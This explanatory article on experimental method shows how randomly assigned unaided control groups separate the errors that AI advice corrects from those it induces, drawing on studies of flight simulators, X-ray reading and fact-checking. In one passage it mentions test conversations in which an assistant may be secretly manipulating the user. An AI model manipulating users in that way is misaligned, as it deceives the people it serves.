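# Using a control group without AI to separate the errors AI advice corrects from the errors it induces

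## What a control group without AI is for

Many people, such as doctors reading scans or investors choosing funds, now make decisions with advice from an AI system. Some of that advice is wrong. People who use AI advice avoid some mistakes but make others they would not have made alone, and a single accuracy figure combines the two effects. To measure them separately, researchers can randomly assign people either to receive the advice or to work without it as a control group, then compare how often each group answers the same questions correctly.

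Suppose a person is asked for the capital of Australia, reads an AI system's answer of Sydney, and also writes Sydney. The correct answer is Canberra. The AI caused the error if the person was going to write Canberra and switched after reading the advice. But Sydney is the country's best-known city, and plenty of people would name it without help. If this person is one of them, the AI changed nothing. The person writes Sydney in both cases, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the AI caused the error.

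An *item* is one question or case with a known correct answer. An *arm* is a group to which people are randomly assigned. The *AI arm* sees AI advice or can ask for it, and the *unaided arm* answers the same items without it. The advice is correct on an *AI-right item* and incorrect on an *AI-wrong item*. These labels also apply in the unaided arm, where they describe the advice a person would have received.

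For each item, a person has an answer they would give without the AI and one they would give with it. Each answer can be right or wrong, so there are four cases.

| | Right with the AI | Wrong with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without the AI** | Right either way | Induced error |
| **Wrong without the AI** | Corrected error | Wrong either way |

A *corrected error* is an answer that is right with the AI and would have been wrong without it. An *induced error* is the reverse. The Sydney answer was wrong with the AI, but nothing observed so far shows whether it would have been right without it.

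Calling an error "induced" means that the advice caused it, not that the person was to blame. Following an adviser that is nearly always right is sensible, even though it will occasionally induce an error. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize the usual definition of good reliance, which is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Under that definition, two people who accept wrong advice are judged the same, even if deciding alone would have given one a much better chance of being right and the other no better chance.

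### Why the AI arm cannot settle it alone

Suppose 100 people in the AI arm read the advice "Sydney" and 60 of them answer wrongly. All 60 might have been wrong without the advice, or all 60 might have known the right answer and abandoned it, and any mixture of the two fits the data equally well. A larger sample would estimate the 60% more precisely but would not narrow the range of explanations, because the AI arm records only final answers, not what participants would have answered without the advice.

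If people in the same arm score 85% on items where the AI's advice is right and 40% on items where it is wrong, the advice may account for only part of the gap. The items the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, in which case accuracy would drop on them even if nobody read the advice.

Much research has nonetheless judged reliance by final answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found about ten that take what they call the traditional view. On that view, anyone who ends up wrong after wrong advice has over-relied on the AI, even if they held the same wrong answer beforehand. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, say the main flaw in this approach is that, without measuring how people do unaided, researchers cannot separate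 reliance on the AI from an outcome that would have occurred without it.

### Asking for an answer before the advice

One remedy is an *ask-first design*, in which each person answers alone, then sees the advice, and then may revise their answer. Psychologists who study advice between humans call this a judge-advisor system, where the judge is whoever makes the final decision. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment on financial decisions, shows the usual steps. Participants made an initial choice and rated their confidence in it. They then saw either a recommendation or the message "No advice available." Finally, they saw the decision again with their first choice already filled in, and could confirm or change it.

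The procedure has become standard. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 studies, while only four showed the advice immediately (some studies did both).

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on it:

*Relative AI reliance* = wrong first answers that people change to correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that meet correct advice

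*Relative self-reliance* = right first answers that people keep against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that meet wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because agreement doesn't show who relied on whom. About half of the studies in the 2026 review use one or both measures, and so does *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once.

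Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on a task in which people judge whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. Each participant saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Among the 100 people who got advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. When these participants started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer about 30% of the time, and when they started out right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer about 28% of the time.

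Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it, but this average can hide larger effects in both directions. If people began equally accurate on the reviews the AI got right and the reviews it got wrong (the published averages do not settle this), the two rates imply that out of every 100 answers, roughly seven went from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong.

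Unlike a control group, this design records each person's own answer before they see the AI's advice, so a researcher can identify the particular people who changed their answer from Canberra to Sydney. The design assumes that, without AI, people would have given the same first answer and kept it. But people sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice, and a researcher running an ask-first experiment will attribute those changes to the AI unless some items are asked again without advice.

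### What answering first does to the advice

A more serious problem is that someone who has just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from someone who sees the question and the advice together. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure "changes the task itself", and suspect that attachment to the first answer explains part of the low relative AI reliance they found.

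The evidence for such an effect is mixed. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's readings along with the image, and others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised their diagnoses. If that holds generally, an ask-first experiment will understate both the errors that advice corrects and the errors it induces among people who consult it straight away. But the study was small, and an earlier crowdsourcing experiment, also led by Fogliato, found that the order made no clear difference to how accurately people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, as Guo and colleagues report.

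Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report a larger test in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. For each case, participants read seven witness testimonies that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. They also saw an assessment from a fictitious AI system, which the researchers had scripted to be correct in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

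Every participant responded to each case twice. In one response, they rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low without AI. In the other, they saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or modify it. Seventy-four participants were randomly assigned to judge without AI first, and the other 76 to see the AI's assessment first.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
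|---|---|---|
| Wrong assessment: own judgment, AI not on screen | 66.2% (49 of 74) | 36.8% (28 of 76) |
| Wrong assessment: response with the AI on screen | 43.2% (32 of 74) | 34.2% (26 of 76) |
| Correct assessments: own judgment right in both cases | 35.1% (26 of 74) | 63.2% (48 of 76) |

The top row looks like a strong case for making people answer first. It is really something else. When the judge-first group gave those judgments, it had not yet seen the AI's view of the case, so the row compares people without the advice to people who have had it. The gap of 29 points is close to what a control group would have revealed about the harm of the wrong assessment, and the bottom row shows the benefit of correct ones in the same way. (It is only close, because by the third case everybody had already watched the AI get two cases right.)

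The middle row, where both groups could see the AI's assessment, shows whether answering first protects people from wrong advice. The judge-first group did 9 points better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the groups were small, the rough 95% interval is wide, from 6 points in favour of seeing the AI first to 25 points in favour of judging first. A second experiment by Agudo and colleagues, with 260 people and nine cases, reduces the uncertainty somewhat. The AI was wrong in three of the nine cases, and with its assessment on screen, 31.3% of the judge-first group got all three right, against 29.5% of the others. The order therefore seems to have had little effect on the aided answers in this task. This is somewhat reassuring for the ask-first design, but the findings on radiologists are a reason not to assume the same elsewhere.

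The judge-first group also shows why agreement with the AI is a poor measure of induced errors. The group's number of right answers on the third case fell from 49 to 32 after the wrong assessment appeared, so at least 17 people abandoned a correct judgment. Only ten people in the group ended up agreeing with the AI, so at least seven of the 17 must have switched to "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the right one. The change of format may have contributed, since these people had first picked a verdict from a list and then had to confirm or modify one they were given.

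### What random assignment supplies

A control group avoids the problem of order because each person answers each item only once. Researchers assign people to the two arms at random, so before the experiment starts the arms differ only by chance, and the role of chance shrinks as the arms grow. The unaided arm's score therefore estimates what the AI arm would have scored on the same items without advice. People in the AI arm can use the advice as they ordinarily would, without first giving an answer they might then defend.

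Separating the errors AI advice corrects from the errors it induces requires a control group without AI. Much of this literature uses "control condition" differently. The control group of Schemmer and colleagues received AI advice without explanations, and the one in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* received advice on every task. Those groups help test the effects of explanations and of withholding advice, but they cannot show what people would have done alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) has the necessary control group. It randomly assigned people either to a condition in which they could consult an AI or to a baseline without one, and gave both groups the same six questions.

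In the earlier example, 60 out of 100 people answered Sydney or some other wrong city after the wrong advice. If 35 out of 100 in the unaided arm also get the item wrong, then about 35 of the 60 errors would have occurred anyway and the advice added about 25, subject to sampling error. This difference in accuracy on AI-wrong items is the *net loss*. The *net gain* is the corresponding difference on AI-right items, where the AI arm should be more accurate. Both are net figures for a whole arm, so they can't show which people make up the 25. The ask-first design tries to identify them.

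## Calculating corrected and induced errors from two groups

Subtracting the control group's accuracy from the AI group's gives the rate of errors the advice corrected minus the rate of errors it induced, because people whose result the advice did not change cancel out.

On an AI-right item, 50 of every 100 people might answer correctly either way, 22 only with the advice, 4 only without it, and 24 not at all. The experimenters can't observe these four numbers, but random assignment gives both arms roughly the same mixture of people. The AI arm therefore scores about 50 + 22 = 72%, and the unaided arm about 50 + 4 = 54%. The 50 is in both scores, so the 18-point gap between them is 22 − 4.

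The same reasoning works for any numbers:

Accuracy in the AI arm = right either way + corrected errors

Accuracy in the unaided arm = right either way + induced errors

Each term is a share of all answers to AI-right items. Subtracting the unaided arm's accuracy from the AI arm's gives the net gain:

*G* = corrected errors − induced errors, on AI-right items

The two accuracy equations also hold for AI-wrong items, with different shares. There the advice should lower accuracy, so the net loss reverses the subtraction to make harm a positive number:

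*L* = induced errors − corrected errors, on AI-wrong items

In the Canberra example, *L* was 25 points.

Ask-first experiments have a counterpart to this figure. On AI-wrong items, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) subtracts the accuracy of people's initial answers from the accuracy of their final answers, so the result has the opposite sign to *L*.

### When a net figure is also a count

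A net loss of 25 percentage points in accuracy could mean 25 induced errors per 100 answers and no corrected ones, or 30 induced and 5 corrected. Wrong advice can correct an error if, for example, a chatbot names Sydney as Australia's capital but mentions that Parliament meets in Canberra, and a reader infers that Canberra is the capital. Correct advice can induce an error when someone distrusts the AI and abandons a right answer because the AI agrees with it.

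Reading *G* as the number of corrected errors, or *L* as the number of induced ones, requires assuming that correct advice never turns a right answer wrong and incorrect advice never turns a wrong answer right. This is the *no-reversal assumption*, which statisticians call monotonicity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the version epidemiologists use, "no prevention", under which exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. They prove that under monotonicity, the share of people whose outcome the exposure changes equals the difference between the two experimental rates. Without monotonicity, the difference is only the minimum for that share, and a later section calculates how much larger the true share could be.

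Data from two groups can contradict the assumption but cannot confirm it. If *G* is clearly below zero, correct advice must have induced some errors. A positive *G* is consistent with the assumption, but also with many induced errors, as long as correct advice corrected more errors than it induced.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) contains a possible case of reversal. It compared people working alone with people who received "Top-2 assistance" on 122 low-confidence items, of which the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. The assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points on the items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, so *L* was −5.3. The 5.3-point gain could easily be chance (p = 0.213), but a real improvement is plausible because the AI appears to have offered two answers, as the name suggests. When the AI was wrong, 22% of the people who adopted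 its suggestion still answered correctly, which would be impossible if it had offered only its one wrong answer.

The paper interprets the contrast between 17.4 and 5.3 as overreliance, and reports that 61% of participants adopted the suggestion when the model was wrong. But participants with AI help did no worse on those items than the unaided group, which gives little support to the idea that adopting the suggestions did harm. Most of those who followed a bad suggestion to a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway.

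### Weighing gains against losses

*G* and *L* describe different items, so adding them up requires knowing how common each kind of item is. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of items it gets right. The AI arm's overall accuracy is then *a* times its accuracy on AI-right items plus (1 − *a*) times its accuracy on AI-wrong items, and the same goes for the unaided arm. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

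Overall change in accuracy = *aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*

This holds whether or not any reversals occur, because it uses only the net figures.

Suppose *G* is 10 points and *L* is 25. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the overall change is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 25, a gain of 6.5 points. At 60% it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 25, a loss of 4 points. The change is zero when *aG* equals (1 − *a*)*L*, and solving for *a* gives the break-even accuracy:

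Break-even accuracy = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Here that is 25/35, or about 71%. The formula is meant for cases where *G* and *L* are both positive. If *L* is zero or negative while *G* is positive, as in the Top-2 figures, the advice causes no net loss to offset, so there is no break-even point.

If people always copy the AI, and without it are equally accurate on AI-right and AI-wrong items, the AI helps whenever it is more accurate than they are. For example, if people alone are right 70% of the time on both kinds of item, copying the AI gives them 100% on AI-right items and 0% on AI-wrong ones, so *G* is 30, *L* is 70 and the break-even accuracy is 70%. People who take the right advice but reject some of the wrong advice have the same *G* and a smaller *L*, so they can benefit from an AI that is less accurate than they are. The break-even accuracy also falls if the AI's mistakes come on items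 that people find hard, because people then have fewer right answers to lose.

When the AI is usually right, its advice can raise overall accuracy even if the net loss on items it gets wrong is much larger than the net gain on items it gets right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time overall, and finds that the benefits of correct advice outweighed the harm from incorrect advice. At 77%, items the AI gets right are 3.3 times as common as items it gets wrong, so the advice lowers overall accuracy only if the net loss is more than 3.3 times the net gain.

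### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people working unaided with people using a decision aid that fails in two ways. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results. The aid was a scripted monitoring system, not AI in today's sense, but the arithmetic is the same.

Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and also had to respond to 100 events. When their aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, they had to press the button for the correct radio frequency. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the button for that gauge, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. If they didn't respond to a gauge within ten seconds, it returned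 to normal and the event counted as missed.

Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was correct on 88 events, silent on six, and misleading on another six. Silence counts as wrong advice here because it implied that nothing needed to be done. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that their gauges and map never would.

On the 88 events with correct prompts, the aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided students 71.85. On the six silent events, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. On the six misleading events, the aided students followed the aid's incorrect prompt an average of 3.92 times. Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68.

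Skitka gives no figure for how students without the aid did on the six misleading events. Accuracy on these events can be compared between the groups, because students without the aid could also get them right or wrong. Skitka makes no comparison because she treats the errors as commission errors, meaning errors of following the aid, which are possible only when there is an aid to follow.

The unaided students' missing average, for the six misleading events, is their total minus their averages for the other events. They got an average of 71.85 of the 88 events right and 5.82 of the six silent ones (6 − 0.18), for a subtotal of 77.67. Their total was 83.68, which leaves 6.01 for the misleading events. The extra 0.01 can be due to rounding, since each published average is rounded to two decimals. The unaided group evidently got about six of the six misleading events right.

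| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a misleading prompt | 2.08 | 6.01 (derived) | −3.93 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The last two differences in the column of event types, −2.26 and −3.93, are the aid's net losses. Skitka does not report the −3.93, which is derived here. As rates, *G* is 11.18/88, or 12.7 points, and *L* is 6.19/12, or 51.6 points. With *a* at 0.88, the formula gives the observed overall gain of 5 points, and the break-even accuracy is about 80%.

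### Checking the derived figure

The subtraction works only if the published averages use compatible scoring, but the scoring rules differ. On the silent events, a student who pressed any button, even a wrong one, was not counted as missing the event. On the misleading events, an error meant following the aid's advice, so a student who ignored the aid and pressed another wrong button would not have been counted as making an error. The figures for the 88 events and for the total are described as correct responses.

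The aided group can be used to test whether this matters, because all of its figures are available. Its 83.03, 3.56 and 2.08 add up to exactly 88.67, the published total. If many students had pressed wrong buttons that the error counts overlooked, the total would have been lower than the sum. Either such responses were very rare or the total used the same lenient scoring for the 12 failures.

The unaided students got 97% of the silent events right but only 82% of the 88 others, although nobody prompted them on either. Lenient scoring of the silent events would explain this gap. The mix of events may also have contributed, since single-gauge events made up 56 of the 100 but only two of the six silent ones. If scoring is the reason, students only had to notice a silent event to be marked correct but had to press the right button for the others, and the overall gain of 4.99 combines the two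 standards.

The rows probably all describe the same 79 students, although the sample sizes implied by the statistical tests differ: 79 for the totals and for the 88 events, but only 64 for the silent events. Recomputing the F statistic for the silent events from the published averages and spread, with groups of 39 and 40, gives about 44.2, close to the reported 44.32. With 64 students, it could be no more than about 36. The lower number is therefore probably a misprint or a by-product of extra terms in the analysis. The commission errors come from 39 aided students, which also fits a total of 79.

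Skitka's discussion section misstates the aided students' accuracy on the six silent events as 65%. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six, so their accuracy was 59%. The 65% matches their error rate on the misleading events, 3.92 out of six. An account of the study in Aviation Today correctly reports that students with the aid made errors on 65% of the false prompts and 41% of the silent events, while those without it made errors on 3% of the silent events.

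Students without the aid may have scored perfectly on the misleading events because the right response was to do nothing. Describing a later experiment with the same simulator, Skitka gives the example of an aid reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. A student without the aid would see a normal gauge and correctly take no action. The net loss is still real, but the six events would then have tested whether a false alarm could prompt people to act, not whether they could solve a problem the aid got wrong.

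The high unaided scores make the losses easier to interpret. The aid can correct only errors that students would have made without it, and the unaided students made almost none on the 12 failures. Practically all 3.93 lost responses on the misleading events must therefore be induced errors, even without the no-reversal assumption. On the silent events, the induced errors lie between 2.26 and 2.44. The gain on the other 88 events is harder to interpret, because the aided students still got about five of them wrong and might have got some of those right without the aid.

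These calculations assume that the two groups of students were comparable at the start. Skitka says the experiment manipulated whether students had the aid, but her description of the method doesn't explain how she divided them.

### What the overall score would have hidden

The totals show only that accuracy was higher with the aid (89%) than without it (84%). On the 12 events where the aid failed, the aided students got fewer than half right (5.64), while the unaided students got nearly all of them right (11.83). The overall gain is less certain than the loss on those 12 events. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published test, is roughly 0.5 to 9.4 events.

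Skitka observes that the aided students performed at almost exactly the aid's own level of 88%. They reached that level without always following the aid. A student who always followed it would have got all 88 correctly prompted events right and all 12 failures wrong. The actual students lost about five points by mishandling correct prompts and regained nearly six by catching some of the aid's failures, so their overall score stayed close to the aid's.

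The same experiment can support opposite conclusions. The abstract of the 1999 article says that participants without the aid "out-performed" those with it on a monitoring task, and the results for events where the aid was silent support this. The NASA report says that the aid modestly improved performance overall, which the totals support.

Which result matters more depends partly on how serious each error is, but the overall change counts every error equally. In this experiment, the aid produced a net 11.18 extra correct responses when it worked and 6.19 fewer when it failed. If the errors it induced when it failed were more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented when it worked, the aid would have done more harm than good. In a cockpit, shutting down a healthy engine because of a false warning could easily be that much worse than reporting a waypoint late.

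### Why another error rate may give another result

Once *G* and *L* are known, the formula can show the effect of a different accuracy. If the flight aid had been right on only half of the events, as the AI was for the hotel reviews used by Schemmer and colleagues, the 5-point gain would become a loss of about 19 points. If it had been right on 99%, the gain would be about 12 points. These calculations give different weights to the same responses, so they predict what people would do with a better or worse aid only if people would rely on it to the same extent.

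Good evidence suggests that they would not. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 193 people to an aid that was right on either 65% or 90% of 120 simulated missions. The aid recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles for each mission, and participants learned after each decision whether it had been right. People with the more reliable aid were more likely to accept its wrong recommendations, and people with the less reliable aid were more likely to reject its right ones. When the aid showed more of its calculations, people with the less reliable aid no longer rejected more of its right recommendations, but people with the more reliable aid still accepted more of its wrong ones.

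The experiment had no unaided group, so *G* and *L* can't be calculated from it, but its results do indicate that both should rise as an aid improves. People check a better aid less, so they take more of its good advice, which raises *G*, and more of its bad advice, which raises *L*. Applying the flight simulator's *L* to an aid that is right 99% of the time would then understate how badly people do when it fails. The estimate of the overall change could be too high or too low, because the simulator's *G* would be too low as well.

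*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but fairly weak response to errors in an experiment with generative AI. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool kept performing as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it was worth about $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five. Its value fell by $0.20, while bids fell by only $0.06. Bidding for a tool is different from accepting a wrong answer from it, so the size of the response may not be the same for advice.

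The kind of failure matters as well as the rate. In the flight simulator, the net loss was about 38 points on silent events and 66 on misleading ones. With the same *G*, an aid that failed only by staying silent would break even at an accuracy of about 75%, and one that failed only by giving false prompts would break even at about 84%. The 80% figure applies to an aid that fails equally often in both ways, as the researchers designed this one to do. *L* therefore depends partly on how a researcher chooses or creates the AI-wrong items.

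## Choosing the items and fixing when the AI is right or wrong

Researchers can use the mistakes an AI makes by itself (*natural errors*), or they can randomly assign participants to see correct or incorrect advice on the same item (*assigned errors*). Natural errors are realistic, but the items an AI gets wrong are often hard for people as well, so a difference between the effects of right and wrong advice may partly reflect the difficulty of the items. Assigned errors avoid this problem because the item stays the same, but the AI might never make those mistakes in practice.

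### Natural errors and the difficulty problem

In this invented example, the AI's errors fall on harder items:

| | Unaided arm | AI arm | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-right items | 80% | 90% | *G* = 10 points |
| AI-wrong items | 50% | 35% | *L* = 15 points |
| Drop between them | 30 points | 55 points | |

Accuracy in the AI arm is 55 points lower on AI-wrong items than on AI-right items. It is also 30 points lower in the unaided arm, so the advice accounts for only 25 points of the drop, though anyone who saw only the AI arm could easily blame it for all 55. Of those 25 points, only 15 are harm, which incorrect advice caused on the AI-wrong items. The other 10 are the accuracy that correct advice added on the AI-right items.

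In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate, either alone or with output from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least certain, people working alone were right 71.3% of the time when its verdict was correct and 61.5% when it was wrong. People who saw the search results and quotations it had found, but not its verdict, scored 79.3% and 64.0%. They did no worse than the unaided group on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, even though the 15-point drop between their two scores looks like overreliance.

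The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the two unaided accuracies imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, but the paper gives 69.3%. If only one of the two is wrong, the unaided drop is about 5 points (if the error is in the accuracy on AI-wrong sentences) or 13 points (if it is in the accuracy on AI-right sentences) instead of 10. A 5-point drop would also mean that the small improvement on AI-wrong sentences was actually a small decline.

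The drop in unaided accuracy from questions the AI gets right to those it gets wrong can be much larger. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI answered 68.9% of questions correctly and the majority of human participants 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. These figures imply that people correctly answered about 60% of the questions the AI got right, but only 29% of those it got wrong. Part of this gap arises because the study pooled questions from several sources, including an expert-level exam on which both people and the AI scored below 20%. Participants could also consult AI tools, so their scores are not purely unaided.

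Items the AI gets wrong are not always harder for people. One of the sources in that study contained conversations in which an assistant might be secretly manipulating the user. People noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links, that people missed. Wrong advice could do a lot of harm on items that people tend to get right and the AI gets wrong, because many people would otherwise answer correctly. But such items may be scarce. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, people were more accurate than the AI by over 20 points on only 11% of questions, while the AI led by that much on 45%.

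With natural errors, an unaided arm accounts for item difficulty in *G* and *L* separately, but not in a comparison between them. In the invented example, *L* is larger than *G*, but this doesn't show that people respond more strongly to wrong advice than to right advice, because they had only 20 points to gain on the AI-right items and 50 to lose on the AI-wrong items.

### Assigning errors at random

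Randomly assigning when the AI is wrong makes *G* and *L* comparable. In the Canberra example, researchers could show half of the AI arm the advice "Canberra" and the other half "Sydney". One unaided arm can serve as the control for both halves, because everybody answers the same question. The unaided arm got 65% right, and people who saw "Sydney" got 40% right, a net loss of 25 points. If people who saw "Canberra" got 90% right, the net gain would also be 25 points. Difficulty cannot explain the 50-point gap between the two halves of the AI arm, but researchers still need the unaided arm to tell how much of the gap is benefit and how much is harm. A 2026 reasoning experiment, discussed in a later section, randomizes correctness this way.

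Researchers can also vary the quality of advice by degrees. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used the average answer of about 50 earlier participants as the advice, shifted at random by a fifth of the scale towards the correct answer, by a fifth away from it, or not at all. The unshifted advice was 80–90% accurate, depending on the task. Good advice may stay on the correct side of the scale even after being shifted away from the correct answer, so anyone using this method to create AI-wrong items would have to check which answers had become wrong.

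Researchers who assign errors have to invent them, and an invented mistake may be easier to spot than a real one, or harder if it is written to persuade. Having an AI argue for the wrong answer should reduce this problem. Jain and colleagues showed one group two AI-written fact-checks of each sentence, one with arguments that it was accurate and the other with arguments that it was not. An experimenter could instead show each person one of the two at random.

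Researchers may place even a convincing error on an item that the AI would never get wrong. Suppose the AI in the invented example is right on 80% of items, unaided accuracy is 74% overall, and people always lose three in ten of their right answers when the advice is wrong. People alone score 50% on the items the AI really gets wrong, so the net loss on those items is 15 points, which is the harm this AI does when it fails. If the researchers spread wrong advice evenly over all the items, the net loss would be 22 points, which is correct for that set of items but overstates the harm from this AI's own errors.

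One compromise is to sample the AI's answer to each item many times and keep the items it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Each person then sees a real answer, and chance determines whether it is correct. Such items exist. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checker 50 times per sentence, and for 280 of 1,918 sentences, its most common verdict made up no more than 62% of the usable samples. But this method leaves out the mistakes an AI makes every time, which may be the most convincing ones.

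Natural errors are the better choice for deciding whether to deploy a particular AI, because *G* and *L* in the break-even formula must come from the items the AI actually gets right and wrong. Assigned errors are better for studying how people respond to wrong advice.

### Why the advice should exist before the experiment

People in the unaided arm see no advice, but their answers still have to be grouped by whether the AI's advice on that item is right or wrong. This is easy if every item comes with one fixed piece of advice, but harder with a chatbot, whose answer depends on what each person types.

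*ChatBench* (2025) shows how much it can matter that people type their own questions to the AI. It examined 116 conversations with Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, in which the person got a question wrong that the model had answered correctly 50 times out of 50 by itself. The model gave the person the correct answer in only 23% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 43% and no clear answer in 34%. In most of them, the person's first real question was not a close copy of the original, and people often left out something essential, such as a number in a maths problem.

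When researchers sort these conversations by whether the chatbot was right, they also sort the people who had them. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot and all ignore its advice. Fifty of them know the subject, ask clear questions and receive correct advice, and they answer correctly 70% of the time. The other fifty ask vague questions and receive wrong advice, and they answer correctly 30% of the time. The unaided arm has the same mixture of people and scores 50%. Comparing each half of the AI arm with that 50% makes correct advice appear to raise accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice appear to lower it by 20 points, even though nobody used the advice.

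Sorting by the chatbot's first answer, as in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), keeps later messages from affecting the label. But if people write their own opening question, that question can still affect it.

*Pre-generated advice* solves this problem. Researchers generate and score the AI's answer to every item in advance, then show the same text to everyone in the AI arm. Each item then has a single right-or-wrong label, which also applies to people who never see the advice. The "Top-2 assistance" in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* was advice of this kind. The researchers prompted the model for its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and let it search the web and run calculations.

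When the advice is pre-generated, people can't ask the AI a follow-up question or challenge it and get a corrected answer. They also can't get a wrong answer by asking badly. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to advice, but not how often they would have obtained good advice in a conversation with the AI.

Researchers can make up for some of this. They can have pilot participants write the questions in their own words, then use the replies that a typical question produces. They can also put the advice behind a button, so people choose whether to read it, and prepare answers to the most likely follow-ups. Jain and colleagues let people open drop-down menus for more detail on each part of the fact-checker's output. But more choice makes the advice people see vary more, so whether the AI is labeled right or wrong should depend on something fixed, such as its opening answer.

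Researchers can still use a live chatbot if they label each item by the AI's answer to its exact wording. This label also works in both arms, but it shows only that the AI can answer the item. The failed conversations in *ChatBench* show that a person may never see that answer.

Even fixed advice can be hard to label as right or wrong. One of the datasets in *Beyond AI advice* comes from an experiment in which ChatGPT judged 40 news headlines, half of them true. It was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers counted "unsure" as incorrect. As a result, 13 of the 19 AI-wrong headlines were ones ChatGPT was unsure about. A net loss on these 19 items would be better evidence of the effect of hedging than of the effect of false advice.

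Advice can also be partly right. Jain and colleagues point out that their fact-checker may have found sound evidence even when its verdict was wrong, which could explain why showing only the evidence did no detectable harm. Researchers should decide how to label hedged and partly correct advice before they see anyone's answers.

### Errors in the answer key

Every label depends on the answer key. If the key contains the same mistake as the AI, wrong advice counts as right, and switching from a correct answer to follow it counts as correcting an error.

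Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much can depend on the answer key. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public collection. The AI had been trained on the collection's labels, and the researchers chose the images so that, by those labels, it was right on 35 and wrong on 15. The same students worked with and without the AI, four weeks apart and in random order, so the study compares two sessions by the same people rather than two separate groups.

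The students were right 60.4% of the time without AI and 65.3% with it, according to the collection's labels. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the images again, without seeing the original labels or the AI's predictions. This panel found 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the students were right 78.4% of the time without AI and 80.8% with it, according to the panel's labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

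Leaving out images made more difference than relabelling the clear images, so the results don't show that bad labels created the benefit. The table gives the odds ratio for a correct answer, which is above 1 if the students did better with AI.

| Images scored | Answer key | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Collection | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 27 unambiguous | Panel | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| 27 unambiguous | Collection | 1.14 | 0.087 |
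| 23 ambiguous | Collection | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| All 50 | Panel, ambiguous images count as healthy | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50 | Panel, ambiguous images count as diseased | 1.11 | 0.271 |

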